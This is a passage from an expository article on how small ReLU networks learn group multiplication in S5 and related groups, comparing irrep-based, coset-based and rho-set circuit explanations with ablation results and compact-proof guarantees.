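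The matrices ρ(xy) can be recovered with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ from the part of the activations that lies in the span of their entries. The projection onto that span has already discarded everything else, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The recovery does show that the neurons together contain all 16 entries of ρ(xy), so some weighted sum of neurons can produce each entry.

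### What the scores look like

If the network uses this method, its scores should be sums of characters, which can be checked from the scores alone. There is one score for each pair of inputs and each candidate, or 120 × 120 × 120 = 1,728,000 in total. Chughtai and colleagues subtracted the average score for each pair, then computed the correlation of the results with each character. It was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. Different characters are perpendicular, so the squares of the correlations add, and the two characters explain 84.8% of the variance.

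The characters explained more of the variance in the main network than in the other three S5 networks of this design that Chughtai and colleagues list individually. In those three, the characters explained only 39%, 59% and 60%, even though the input weights lay almost entirely in the expected spaces. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ReLUs, which leave terms in the neurons that the output layer can't fully separate from ρ(xy).

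### Removing parts of the computation

Such correlations do not show that the network uses what it contains, so Chughtai and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that gives all 120 candidates the same probability has a loss of ln 120, or about 4.79.

| Change to the main network | Loss |
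|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard ρ(xy) term from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(xy) term from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons with exact entries of ρ(xy) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the standard character from the scores | 7.23 |
| Remove the sign character from the scores | 0.0006 |
| Remove both characters from the scores | 7.60 |

The network did worse than uniform guessing without the standard product term, which accounts for only about a ninth of the variance of the standard neurons. Removing the ρ(x) and ρ(y) terms or the unexplained 12% made no difference to the loss. The information the network needs is therefore in the entries of ρ(xy). These experiments do not show how the network computes those entries.

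The product terms also helped to explain the timing of grokking. Chughtai and colleagues tracked the loss on the training pairs with the product terms removed, which shows how well the network can do by memorising alone. This loss began to rise around epoch 2,200, long before the network improved on unseen pairs, and the sum of the squared weights fell between those two points. The sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual shift from memorised answers to the general method. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, probably drove the shift, since the general method needs smaller weights.

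### The multiplication that nobody had explained

For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could show exactly how ReLUs multiply. With s and t as before,

2st = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(−s + t).

Four neurons are enough if the output weights supply the plus and minus signs. In the main network, four of the seven sign neurons fired when the signs of x and y agreed, and three when they differed.

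The standard irrep requires the product of two 4 × 4 matrices. For two numbers p and q that can only be −1, 0 or 1, as most of the entries were in the coordinates they chose, Chughtai and colleagues offered a similar formula:

pq = ReLU(p + q − 1) + ReLU(−p − q − 1) − ReLU(p − q − 1) − ReLU(−p + q − 1).

The main network can't be using this formula for every product. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry takes 64 products and thus 256 neurons, but only 119 neurons serve the standard irrep. The formula also needs the constant −1 inside each ReLU. The hidden layer has no bias term to provide it, and the input weights contain almost nothing of the trivial irrep, the only irrep that could provide it. Chughtai and colleagues did not expect the network to multiply entry by entry. They suggested that it used a more efficient matrix algorithm but did not identify one, which left the central step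 of their account unexplained.

Their appendix contains a hint of another explanation. When they used t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and keeps neighbours together where possible, the input tables formed clusters, each a coset of a 12-element subgroup. The subgroup varied from run to run, and since t-SNE involves chance, they could not tell whether the clusters meant anything.

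### Neurons that are constant on cosets

Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, training 128 networks on S5 with the same architecture and the same 40% of the pairs. They also trained 100 networks of 256 neurons each on S6, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects.

The values that reach neuron i before the ReLU are lᵢ(x), from the left input, and rᵢ(y), from the right. A histogram of lᵢ(x) for one neuron showed a few sharp spikes, because the value was nearly the same for all the permutations in each coset of F20, a subgroup with 20 elements and six cosets. If the five objects are numbered 0 to 4, F20 consists of the permutations that send n to an + b modulo 5, with a not zero.

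To look for this pattern systematically, Stander and colleagues defined the concentration of a function f on the cosets of a subgroup H as

C(f) = (sum over cosets of the variance of f within the coset) / (variance of f over the whole group).

The measure is 0 if f is constant on every coset. It adds up the variances within cosets instead of averaging them, so a function unrelated to the cosets scores roughly the number of cosets. For the F20 neuron, the measure was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps, so the variance within each of the six cosets was on average about half the total variance. By step 130,000, the measure had fallen below 10⁻⁵.

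S5 has 156 subgroups, few enough to test them all on every neuron and keep the one with the lowest score. The identity subgroup must be excluded because its cosets have one element each, so every function scores zero on it. Over 99.2% of the neurons in the S5 and S6 networks scored below 1 for some subgroup. In the median S5 network, 104 of the 128 neurons scored below 10⁻⁵.

Such low values are a new finding beyond what Chughtai and colleagues had reported, because a function can lie in the matrix-entry space of an irrep without being constant on any cosets. Wu and colleagues give the example of the standard character, which reaches its maximum only at the identity and so cannot be constant on a coset that contains the identity and another element.

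### How a neuron compares two cosets

The simplest neurons of this kind use A5, the group of even permutations. Suppose a neuron adds the sign of x to minus the sign of y. If the signs are equal, the sum is 0. If x is even and y is odd, the sum is 2 and the neuron fires. If x is odd and y is even, the sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. So xy is odd whenever the neuron fires, and even in two of the three cases where it doesn't. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for the sign. Stander and colleagues agree with Chughtai and colleagues on this part of the computation.

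The same approach does not work directly for other subgroups, apart from the trivial cases, because their left and right cosets differ, so the cosets of x and y do not determine the coset of xy. The networks instead use right cosets for x and left cosets for y. To determine whether xy sends object 1 to place 5, it is enough to know where y sends 1 and which object x sends to 5. The first identifies a left coset of the subgroup that fixes 1, and the second identifies a right coset of the subgroup that fixes 5.

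In the example that Stander and colleagues describe, the neuron gives each of the five possibilities its own value:

| Object k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l(x) if x sends k to 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| r(y) if y sends 1 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose y sends 1 to 2. If x sends 2 to 5, then xy sends 1 to 5, and the values 2 and −2 cancel. If x sends 1 to 5 instead, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2, and the neuron fires. In general, the two values cancel exactly when xy sends 1 to 5, so if the neuron fires, xy does not send 1 to 5.

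A neuron can output zero even when xy does not send 1 to 5. The sum l(x) + r(y) is zero for 5 of the 25 combinations of cosets, positive for 10 and negative for 10. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros too, so xy sends 1 to 5 in only 5 of the 15 combinations where the neuron outputs zero. A second neuron, whose input values have the opposite signs, has a positive output for the 10 negative sums. Together the two neurons compute |l(x) + r(y)|, which is zero only if xy sends 1 to 5.

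There are 25 such questions, one for each object and each place it could go, and together the answers identify a permutation. When the neuron for the question of whether 1 goes to 5 fires, the output layer lowers the score of every candidate that sends 1 to 5. This never lowers the score of the right answer, but a wrong candidate sends at least two objects to the wrong place, and the neurons for those objects lower its score. Stander and colleagues note that the same construction works for every subgroup except A5, and many of their networks mixed neurons for several subgroups.

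### Ablations and interventions

To check that the coset neurons account for the networks' accuracy, Stander and colleagues removed the other neurons. When they removed every neuron with a concentration of 1 or more, accuracy was unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. With the threshold lowered to 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 neurons and kept perfect accuracy. At 10⁻⁷, accuracy fell sharply in many networks, although the median network was still perfectly accurate without 42 of its neurons.

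These deletions show that the neurons most sharply concentrated on cosets are enough to perform the task. This result isn't evidence against the matrix multiplication explanation, because the same neurons also lie in the matrix-entry spaces of irreps.

Stander and colleagues also changed the networks in ways meant to break the coset mechanism or leave it intact. Reversing the sign of only the left inputs, for example, should stop the values from cancelling when they ought to, whereas reversing both sides should do no harm. Wu and colleagues later ran the same tests on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity and the whole group, so no network could solve the task with cosets. The results on both groups were:

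| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Addition modulo 53: accuracy | Addition modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right input tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left inputs | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
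| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

Every change had an effect in the same direction on both groups. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation but did not. They still give it little support, because networks that cannot use cosets react in the same way.

The fall in loss with the absolute value looked like the most distinctive result. Stander and colleagues expected it, because the absolute value lets one neuron do the work of two, and they called it a "very strange property" that matrix multiplication would not predict. However, it also follows from what Chughtai and colleagues had measured. For any number s,

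ReLU(s) = s/2 + |s|/2.

In these neurons, s is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, so s/2 contains no ρ(xy) term and the whole term comes from |s|/2. Replacing the ReLU with |s| therefore exactly doubles it. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the ρ(xy) term is the only part of the neurons that affects the loss, so the replacement should roughly double the useful part of the scores. In a network that is already nearly always right, doubling the scores roughly squares the loss. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², which accounts for most of the fall in loss.

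### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues answered the earlier paper point by point. They argued that cosets explain most of its evidence equally well, and reported that they could not reproduce the rest. They also argued that only cosets explain some of their own observations.

They agreed that the weights concentrate on a few irreps, but found no sign that the input tables store matrices, except the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign irrep. Cosets can produce the same concentration. If a function is constant on the cosets of a subgroup H, it can only contain the irreps that occur when the group permutes those cosets. The dimensions of these irreps, counted as often as they occur, add up to the number of cosets:

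| Subgroup of S5 | Elements | Cosets | Irreps, besides the trivial one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 60 | 2 | Sign |
| Permutations that fix one object | 24 | 5 | Standard |
| F20 | 20 | 6 | Second five-dimensional |
| Permutations that keep two objects in a pair | 12 | 10 | Standard, first five-dimensional |
| Rotations and reflections of a pentagon | 10 | 12 | Sign, both five-dimensional |

A neuron that takes one value on each of the five cosets of a subgroup fixing one object can contain only the trivial and standard irreps. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero, so a neuron with these values has no trivial part and lies entirely in the standard irrep's 16-dimensional space, where Chughtai and colleagues found the weights.

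They also reproduced the correlation between scores and characters, and explained it by counting shared cosets. A candidate z gets a high score when it lies in many of the same cosets as xy, and the number of cosets they share is closely related to the character. For the subgroups that fix one object, the two are the same up to a constant, since the standard character is the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place, minus 1.

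Real coset neurons fire more strongly when the two values are further apart, so they do not count every mismatch equally. For a complete set of 25 neurons with the evenly spaced values from the example, the standard character explains only 53% of the variance in their scores, even though the right answer always scores highest. Neurons of this kind should therefore produce scores that differ substantially from a sum of characters, as in most of the S5 networks that Chughtai and colleagues list, so there is no need to assume an imperfect matrix multiplication.

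Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, again except for the sign irrep. This is consistent with the earlier paper, which had found the entries of ρ(xy) in the neurons but not the steps that produced them.

The remaining arguments concern evidence that only cosets would explain. The sharp values on cosets are the most convincing, since nothing in the three-step method requires them. Stander and colleagues also compared the output weights of different neurons. The average correlation was 0.814 between neurons for the same coset, but −0.002 between neurons with different subgroups of the same type, such as the subgroups that fix object 1 and object 2. Neurons of this second kind often share an irrep. If a network used the standard irrep as one undivided unit, there would be no reason for its neurons to fall into these groups, although their output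 weights could still be uncorrelated if they pointed in many directions.

Finally, subgroups and irreps do not match one to one. S5 has 156 subgroups and seven irreps, and S6 has 1,455 subgroups and 11 irreps. For the subgroup of pentagon symmetries, Stander and colleagues found neurons that used one of S5's two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the second in others. In their view, the neurons did the same job in both cases, so describing them by irrep separates neurons that perform the same computation.

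This argument also shows that the coset explanation is incomplete. A neuron that is constant on the cosets of the pentagon group could mix both five-dimensional irreps and the sign irrep, but the trained neurons each used only one. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain why. A 2026 proof by He and colleagues shows that training drives each neuron to a single irrep and its conjugate, but it applies to networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU and that train on every pair.

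### The disagreement in 2024

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, the work by Chughtai and colleagues "alleges to find a different algorithm" for the same problem. For the standard irrep, though, the two descriptions of what the neurons produce are closer than this wording suggests. The answers to the 25 coset questions about xy are the entries of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of xy. This permutation representation is the direct sum of the standard irrep and the trivial one. A network that computes all 25 answers therefore has the matrix ρ(xy), up to a change of coordinates.

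For the same reason, removing the standard ρ(xy) term would damage a network that uses cosets just as badly. The rise in loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55 shows that the term is essential, but not how the network computes it. The concentration of the weights on irreps, the correlation of the scores with characters and the fall in loss with the absolute value are also consistent with both explanations.

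Researchers still disagreed about how the hidden layer gets from x and y to information about xy. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a matrix multiplication but could not explain how the ReLUs carry it out. Stander and colleagues proposed a concrete mechanism, in which neurons compare cosets and output zero when the values cancel, but it did not determine the network's weights. Wu and colleagues pointed out in October 2024 that many sets of values cancel in the right places, and that some of them would also come close to cancelling in the wrong ones, which would make the network fail. The coset explanation also left out the constant b(z) that the networks add to each candidate's score. Wu and colleagues then examined which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses and found a structure that accounts for both the irreps and the cosets.

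## How do neurons that each compute one number handle a four-dimensional feature?

A hidden neuron outputs a single number, so it cannot represent a point in the four-dimensional space of the standard irrep. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues found, a neuron compares one coordinate of the left input's point with one coordinate of the right input's point. The circuit has a neuron for every such pair of coordinates, and the output layer combines the results.

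### What one neuron computes

A circuit consists of an irrep ρ, a ρ-set B of vectors that the irrep permutes, and one more vector a. It has a neuron for each ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors from B, including the pairs in which b and b′ are the same vector. Up to scale, the neuron's three weight functions are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′.

All the neurons in a circuit share the same a. In trained networks, Wu and colleagues often found several neurons for one pair, but the neurons' total contribution was the same for every pair. A network usually contains several circuits and adds their scores.

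The smallest ρ-set of the standard irrep of S5 has five vectors, so its circuit has 25 neurons. Let bᵢ be the vector with 4/5 in its i-th coordinate and −1/5 in the other four, for i from 1 to 5. Let a be (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), and write a[k] for its k-th coordinate.

The matrix ρ(x) moves the coordinate in position k to position x(k). Position i of ρ(x)a therefore holds a[x⁻¹(i)], where x⁻¹(i) is the object that x sends to i. The dot product with bᵢ picks out exactly this coordinate, because the coordinates of ρ(x)a sum to zero and the −1/5 terms have no effect. On the right, ρ(y) turns bⱼ into the vector numbered y(j), so a · ρ(y)bⱼ = a[y(j)]. Neuron (i, j) computes

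ReLU( a[x⁻¹(i)] − a[y(j)] ).

This is a coset neuron. Its two terms cancel whenever xy sends j to i. Stander and colleagues described this kind of neuron, using neuron (5, 1) as their example.

### From 25 neurons to a score

The output weight of neuron (i, j) for candidate z is −4/5 if z sends j to i, and 1/5 otherwise. So the neuron adds a fifth of its activation to every candidate's score and subtracts its whole activation from the scores of candidates that send j to i.

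The added part is the same for every candidate and every pair of inputs. As i runs from 1 to 5, x⁻¹(i) runs through all five objects, and y(j) does the same as j varies. The 25 neurons therefore always hold the same 25 numbers in some order: fifteen zeros, four 2s, three 4s, two 6s and one 8. They add up to 40, and a fifth of that is 8. The neurons that subtract from candidate z are the five numbered (z(j), j), so

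score(z) = 8 − Σⱼ ReLU( a[x⁻¹z(j)] − a[y(j)] ).

For z = xy, x⁻¹z(j) equals y(j), so all five terms vanish and the score is 8.

No other candidate can reach 8. The five differences inside the ReLUs always sum to zero, because x⁻¹z(j) and y(j) both run through all the coordinates of a as j varies. If none of the differences is positive, none can be negative, so all five are zero. Since the coordinates of a are distinct, x⁻¹z(j) = y(j) for every j, and z = xy. A wrong candidate therefore has at least one positive difference, which is at least 2, so its score is at most 6.

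Four wrong candidates score 6, twelve score 4, and the other 103 score between 2 and −4. Each of the four that score 6 results from applying y, swapping one pair of neighboring objects (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5), and then applying x. Swapping objects 1 and 5 instead gives a score of 0. The standard character would give the same score to all ten candidates that differ from xy by a single swap, but the circuit's ranking of them depends on a.

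The right answer outscores the best wrong one by the smallest gap between two coordinates of a. For a given length of a, this gap is largest when the coordinates are evenly spaced. If two coordinates are equal, the right answer ties with a wrong one. For example, with a = (4, −1, −1, −1, −1), 24 candidates tie for first at 4 and the other 96 score −1. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer attains the highest score for any a, but the proof allows ties.

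### A worked product

Let y swap 1 and 2, and let x be the five-cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Their product xy sends 1 to 3, leaves 2 in place, and sends 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. The 25 neurons have these activations:

| Left coordinate | j = 1 (right: 2) | j = 2 (right: 4) | j = 3 (right: 0) | j = 4 (right: −2) | j = 5 (right: −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1: −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
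| i = 2: 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| i = 3: 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| i = 4: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| i = 5: −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A candidate z selects the cell in row z(j) of each column j. Since z is a permutation, it also selects one cell from each row. The score of z is 8 minus the sum of the selected cells.

The right answer selects rows 3, 2, 4, 5 and 1, where the cell in every column is zero. The permutation x, as a candidate answer, selects rows 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1. One of its cells is a 2, and it scores 6. The identity selects the diagonal, which contains three 2s, and scores 2. Fifteen of the 25 cells are zero, but the right answer is the only permutation that selects only zeros.

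### Why the inputs do not matter separately

The same argument works for other irreps and ρ-sets, with a change of variables in place of the counting. Every group element only permutes the vectors in B, and the circuit sums over all pairs of them. We can therefore replace each b with ρ(x)b and each b′ with ρ(y⁻¹)b′ without changing the sum. The score becomes

score(z) = −Σ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU( a · (b − b′) ),

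where the sum runs over all pairs (b, b′).

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Wu and colleagues call a function that depends only on this combination bi-equivariant. Changing the inputs reassigns the same scores among the candidates, so the right answer's lead over the next-highest score is the same for all 14,400 input pairs.

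Geometrically, the formula takes the inner product of the matrix ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) with a fixed matrix that depends on a and B. This defines a flat boundary in the 16-dimensional space of 4 × 4 matrices, with the identity matrix, which corresponds to the right answer, on one side and the other 119 matrices on the other. The trace that Chughtai and colleagues proposed is the special case in which the fixed matrix is the identity. The network's boundary is tilted relative to the one the trace gives.

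The proof that the right answer ranks first applies to any irrep that, combined with copies of the trivial irrep, forms a permutation representation. These irreps include the standard irrep and the five-dimensional irrep of S5 whose smallest ρ-set has six vectors. For that five-dimensional irrep, 36 neurons are enough.

The sign irrep needs only two neurons. If s, t and v are the signs of x, y and z, the neurons compute ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s), which add up to |s − t|, or 1 − st. With output weight −v, they contribute −v + vst to the score of z. The constant b(z), which the coset explanation left out, cancels the −v, leaving vst, the sign of x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Adding this to the worked circuit raises the right answer's score from 8 to 9 and lowers the best wrong answers' scores from 6 to 5, doubling the lead.

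### Where the matrix product comes from

The circuit explains how ReLUs produce the entries of ρ(xy), which Chughtai and colleagues had found in the hidden layer but could not account for.

The average output of neuron (i, j) over all input pairs with the same product xy depends on whether xy sends j to i. If it does, every output is zero. If it does not, x⁻¹(i) and y(j) are different objects, and all 20 ordered pairs of different objects are equally common, so the average is 40/20 = 2. The part of the neuron's output that depends only on the product is therefore 2 when entry (i, j) of the permutation matrix of xy is 0, and 0 when that entry is 1. One comparison gives one matrix entry without multiplying any numbers.

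For a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), we can also calculate how the variance of such a neuron splits into parts and compare the result with what Chughtai and colleagues measured in their main network:

| Part of the neurons' variance | Calculated for the circuit | Measured in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of ρ(x) | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| Entries of ρ(y) | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Entries of ρ(xy) | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| None of these | 10.6% | 12.0% |

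The agreement is close, considering that the calculation assumes a vector a that nobody fitted to the network. Evenly spaced coordinates give the largest possible share of ρ(xy), while a = (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) would give only 4.8%. The measured 11.3% therefore suggests that the network's coordinates were nearly evenly spaced. However, the comparison only tests individual neurons, and any neuron that compares two cosets using these values would match the calculation equally well.

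The parts that depend on x alone or y alone cancel when the output layer adds up all 25 neurons. This fits the finding that deleting these parts from the main network did not affect its loss. The ρ(xy) parts add up to exactly twice the standard character. The remaining tenth of each neuron's variance does not cancel, which is why the standard character explains only about half of the variance in the scores. The contribution of this remainder to the scores also depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so it is not random error.

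The dimensions differ between the layers. The input weights on each side carry only the four coordinates of a point in an orbit. Comparing five readings from the left with five from the right gives 25 product terms. Once we subtract their averages, these terms span all 16 dimensions of the matrix-entry space. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry with the 2023 ReLU formula would have taken 256 neurons instead of 25.

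### How the irrep and coset accounts fit together

Each of the two earlier accounts describes a property of a single weight function on the group. Wu and colleagues call the first property irrep sparsity, meaning that the function is a combination of the matrix entries of one irrep. They call the second coset concentration, meaning that the function is constant on the cosets of some subgroup other than the identity.

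Every input weight function in the circuit has both properties. It has the form b · ρ(g)a, so it is a linear combination of entries of ρ(g). Composing g on the appropriate side with an element that fixes b leaves the value unchanged, so the function is also constant on cosets of the stabiliser of b. Wu and colleagues call such a function a projected ρ-set if b belongs to a ρ-set and has a stabiliser larger than the identity.

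Neither irrep sparsity nor coset concentration alone makes a function a projected ρ-set. The standard character is irrep-sparse but not constant on any cosets. The function that equals 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is coset-concentrated, but it always contains some of the trivial irrep. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties is a projected ρ-set. They write the function as a projection of the group's action on the cosets, split that action into irreps, and use irrep sparsity to discard all but one piece.

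Their proof holds only if the irrep occurs just once in the action on the cosets, a condition they do not state. One function that shows why this matters is the number of objects among 3 and 4 that a permutation leaves in place, minus its average of 2/5. This function lies in the standard irrep's matrix-entry space, and it stays the same if 1 and 2 are swapped before the permutation is applied. But its coefficient matrix has rank two, so it is a sum of two projections and cannot be written as one. The condition does hold for the standard irrep and the subgroup that fixes one object, and the trained neurons had coefficient matrices of rank about one in any case. For these neurons, then, the irrep and coset accounts describe different aspects of the same weights.

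Coset concentration and irrep sparsity together do not explain how the neurons work as a group. Coset concentration allows any five values on the five cosets, and irrep sparsity requires only that they sum to zero. In the circuit, every neuron also uses the same five values up to scale, the right input subtracts what the left input adds, every pair of vectors has a neuron, and the output weights follow from b and b′. This additional structure determines what happens when two cosets do not match, whereas Stander and colleagues had identified what happens in the matching case.

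### Turning the explanation into a proof

Deleting or altering parts of a network had not distinguished the earlier explanations, so Wu and colleagues used a different test, a compact proof. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the accuracy returned is low, often zero.

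Without an explanation, one can still run the network on all 14,400 pairs, which gives the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it leads to a good guarantee with less computation. For the circuit, the program has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose neurons follow the circuit exactly, using the a and the ρ-sets that best fit the real weights.
2. Compute the lead of the right answer in the idealised network. Since the lead is the same for all pairs, one pair is enough.
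3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

Up to a constant factor, brute force takes 120³ operations per neuron, while the program takes 120². The program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, not counting the time needed to find the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

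Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks of 128 neurons on S5 from different random starting weights. All had an accuracy of essentially 100%. The guarantees were:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% |
| ρ-set circuit | 50.4% |
| ρ-set circuit, the 55 networks without a known deviation | 91.7% |
| Cosets | 0% |

The guarantees from the ρ-set circuit were mostly either close to 100% or zero, so the mean of 50.4% describes a typical network poorly. The explanation is close to complete for roughly half of the networks (45 of the 100 had a guarantee of at least 95%), but it guarantees nothing for most of the rest.

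The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network. The program based on it had to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves open, such as the values on the cosets and the output weights. The idealised networks it built had a positive lead, but the limit on their distance from the real networks was much larger than that lead. Wu and colleagues caution that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, so a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for one, because it can't result from a lucky choice of test inputs.

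Replacing all the weights with their idealised versions lowered the loss in every network without a known deviation from the circuit. The remaining differences between those networks and the circuit were therefore imperfections that the networks did not depend on, which is further evidence for the circuit in these cases.

Someone still had to write such a program by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks. It outlines a way to construct such proofs, in principle, from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers.

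### The networks that the circuit does not explain

In each of the other 45 networks, Wu and colleagues found at least one of two deviations. Either one breaks a condition that the change of variables relies on.

In some networks, different neurons have different values of a. After the change of variables, the term inside the ReLU still depends on x and y separately, so the lead can vary between input pairs. These networks had higher losses and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had stopped at a worse solution.

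In other networks, some pairs (b, b′) have no neuron, so the sum no longer runs over a complete set, and renaming its vectors changes it. Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as a sum over well-spaced points approximates an integral. Networks trained on modular addition appear to do something similar with the phases of their waves.

The 55 networks without a known deviation have an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire 50.4% average across all 100 networks (0.55 × 91.7% = 50.4%). The 45 deviating networks therefore contribute practically nothing to that average, although they answer nearly every pair correctly, and nobody has yet fully explained how they do it.

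The share of deviating networks was similar for S4, at 48%, and much higher for A5, at 78%. In both groups, missing pairs were far more common than in S5. A complete circuit for the 12 corners of an icosahedron needs 144 neurons, more than half of the 256 in the A5 networks. Wu and colleagues observed that pairs are missing more often when the ρ-sets are large relative to the group. They tried to encourage complete circuits in A5 by widening the hidden layer and weakening the weight decay, but had little success.

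### Does training have to produce such neurons?

He and colleagues prove that training drives each neuron to a single irrep and its conjugate, which explains part of the structure. They also prove that the neuron's coefficient matrices for this irrep become rank one for almost every random starting point. The output coefficients become proportional to the product of the right and left coefficients, a relation that Wu and colleagues had measured in ReLU networks.

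The theorem assumes that the neurons square their inputs, that the network trains on the complete multiplication table, and that the scores stay small enough to replace the loss with a simpler approximation. It also assumes that training first follows a continuous path on which each neuron's weight vectors keep a fixed length, and then adjusts how strongly the neurons contribute. Because the network sees every pair during training, the theorem does not cover grokking.

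When He and colleagues trained their network on C7⋊C3, which has three-dimensional irreps, the second-largest singular value of the coefficient matrices shrank towards zero relative to the largest, so the matrices approached rank one. The alignment between the layers approached its maximum, and the network reached perfect accuracy. Their proof of perfect accuracy covers only abelian groups in which no nontrivial irrep is its own conjugate, so for non-abelian groups the result is experimental.

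A rank-one coefficient matrix gives a neuron its own a and b, but the theorem does not imply that neurons share an a or that their vectors b form a finite ρ-set. The proof uses an approximation in which each neuron evolves independently, so any coordination would have to come from a later stage of training, from the ReLU or from weight decay. He et al. list the distribution of the learned directions for irreps of more than one dimension as an open problem.

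Neurons that do influence one another may divide the computation differently. In *Learning words in groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) studied networks in which each hidden unit multiplies a function of x by a function of y. They conclude that these networks learn efficient ways to multiply the matrices of each irrep, like Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven products instead of eight. One of Strassen's seven products uses coefficient matrices of rank two, so a network that implemented his algorithm exactly would violate the rank-one pattern. This need not contradict the theorem, because Shutman and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the multiplication table numerically, which requires the units to compensate for one another's errors.

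Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, later trained ReLU networks on 40% of the S5 pairs and confined the input weight tables to the 16-dimensional matrix-entry space of a four-dimensional irrep. The median number of steps before the network generalised fell from 64,050 to 150. This suggests that most of the usual delay comes from finding that space.

A correct solution doesn't need all 16 dimensions. In the worked circuit, with one shared a, the input tables on each side use only four of them, and the correct answer still scores highest for every pair. Jeong and colleagues argue that the network does need all 16, because the solution with the largest possible margin uses every matrix entry of both inputs. Using every entry may increase a solution's margin or make it easier to find.

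### The Chinese Remainder Theorem as a rival description

A separate line of work proposes one algorithm for all groups. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number's remainders modulo 3 and 5 determine it modulo 15. Each remainder identifies a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use an approximate version of this theorem. A neuron in these networks is positive on an approximate coset, which is a set of numbers that is close to a true coset or plays the same role when no suitable subgroup exists. The number of frequencies the network needs then grows only with the logarithm of n. The abstract of a talk, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations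 in Neural Networks*, presents the seemingly conflicting circuit descriptions as versions of this algorithm.

The published tests do not reach irreps of three or more dimensions:

| Work | Groups | Largest real irrep |
|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* | Addition modulo n | 2 |
| McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* | Several clocks with p hours each | 2 |
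| *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* | Symmetries of regular polygons | 2 |

The tori that McCracken and colleagues found lie in four dimensions, but each is the product of two circles that the group rotates separately, so the four-dimensional space splits into two planes. The work on polygons includes non-abelian groups, but its extension to all groups is a conjecture.

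S5 would be a hard test of that conjecture. In modular addition, each remainder problem is itself a smaller addition problem, because the cosets of any subgroup form a group. In S5, A5 is the only nontrivial proper subgroup whose cosets form a group. The right answer still lies in an intersection of cosets, one for each object's destination, but finding where xy sends object 1 is not a smaller multiplication problem of the same kind. The ρ-set circuit solves this problem by comparing left and right cosets directly.

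## In what sense can the subspace not be split into one-dimensional features?

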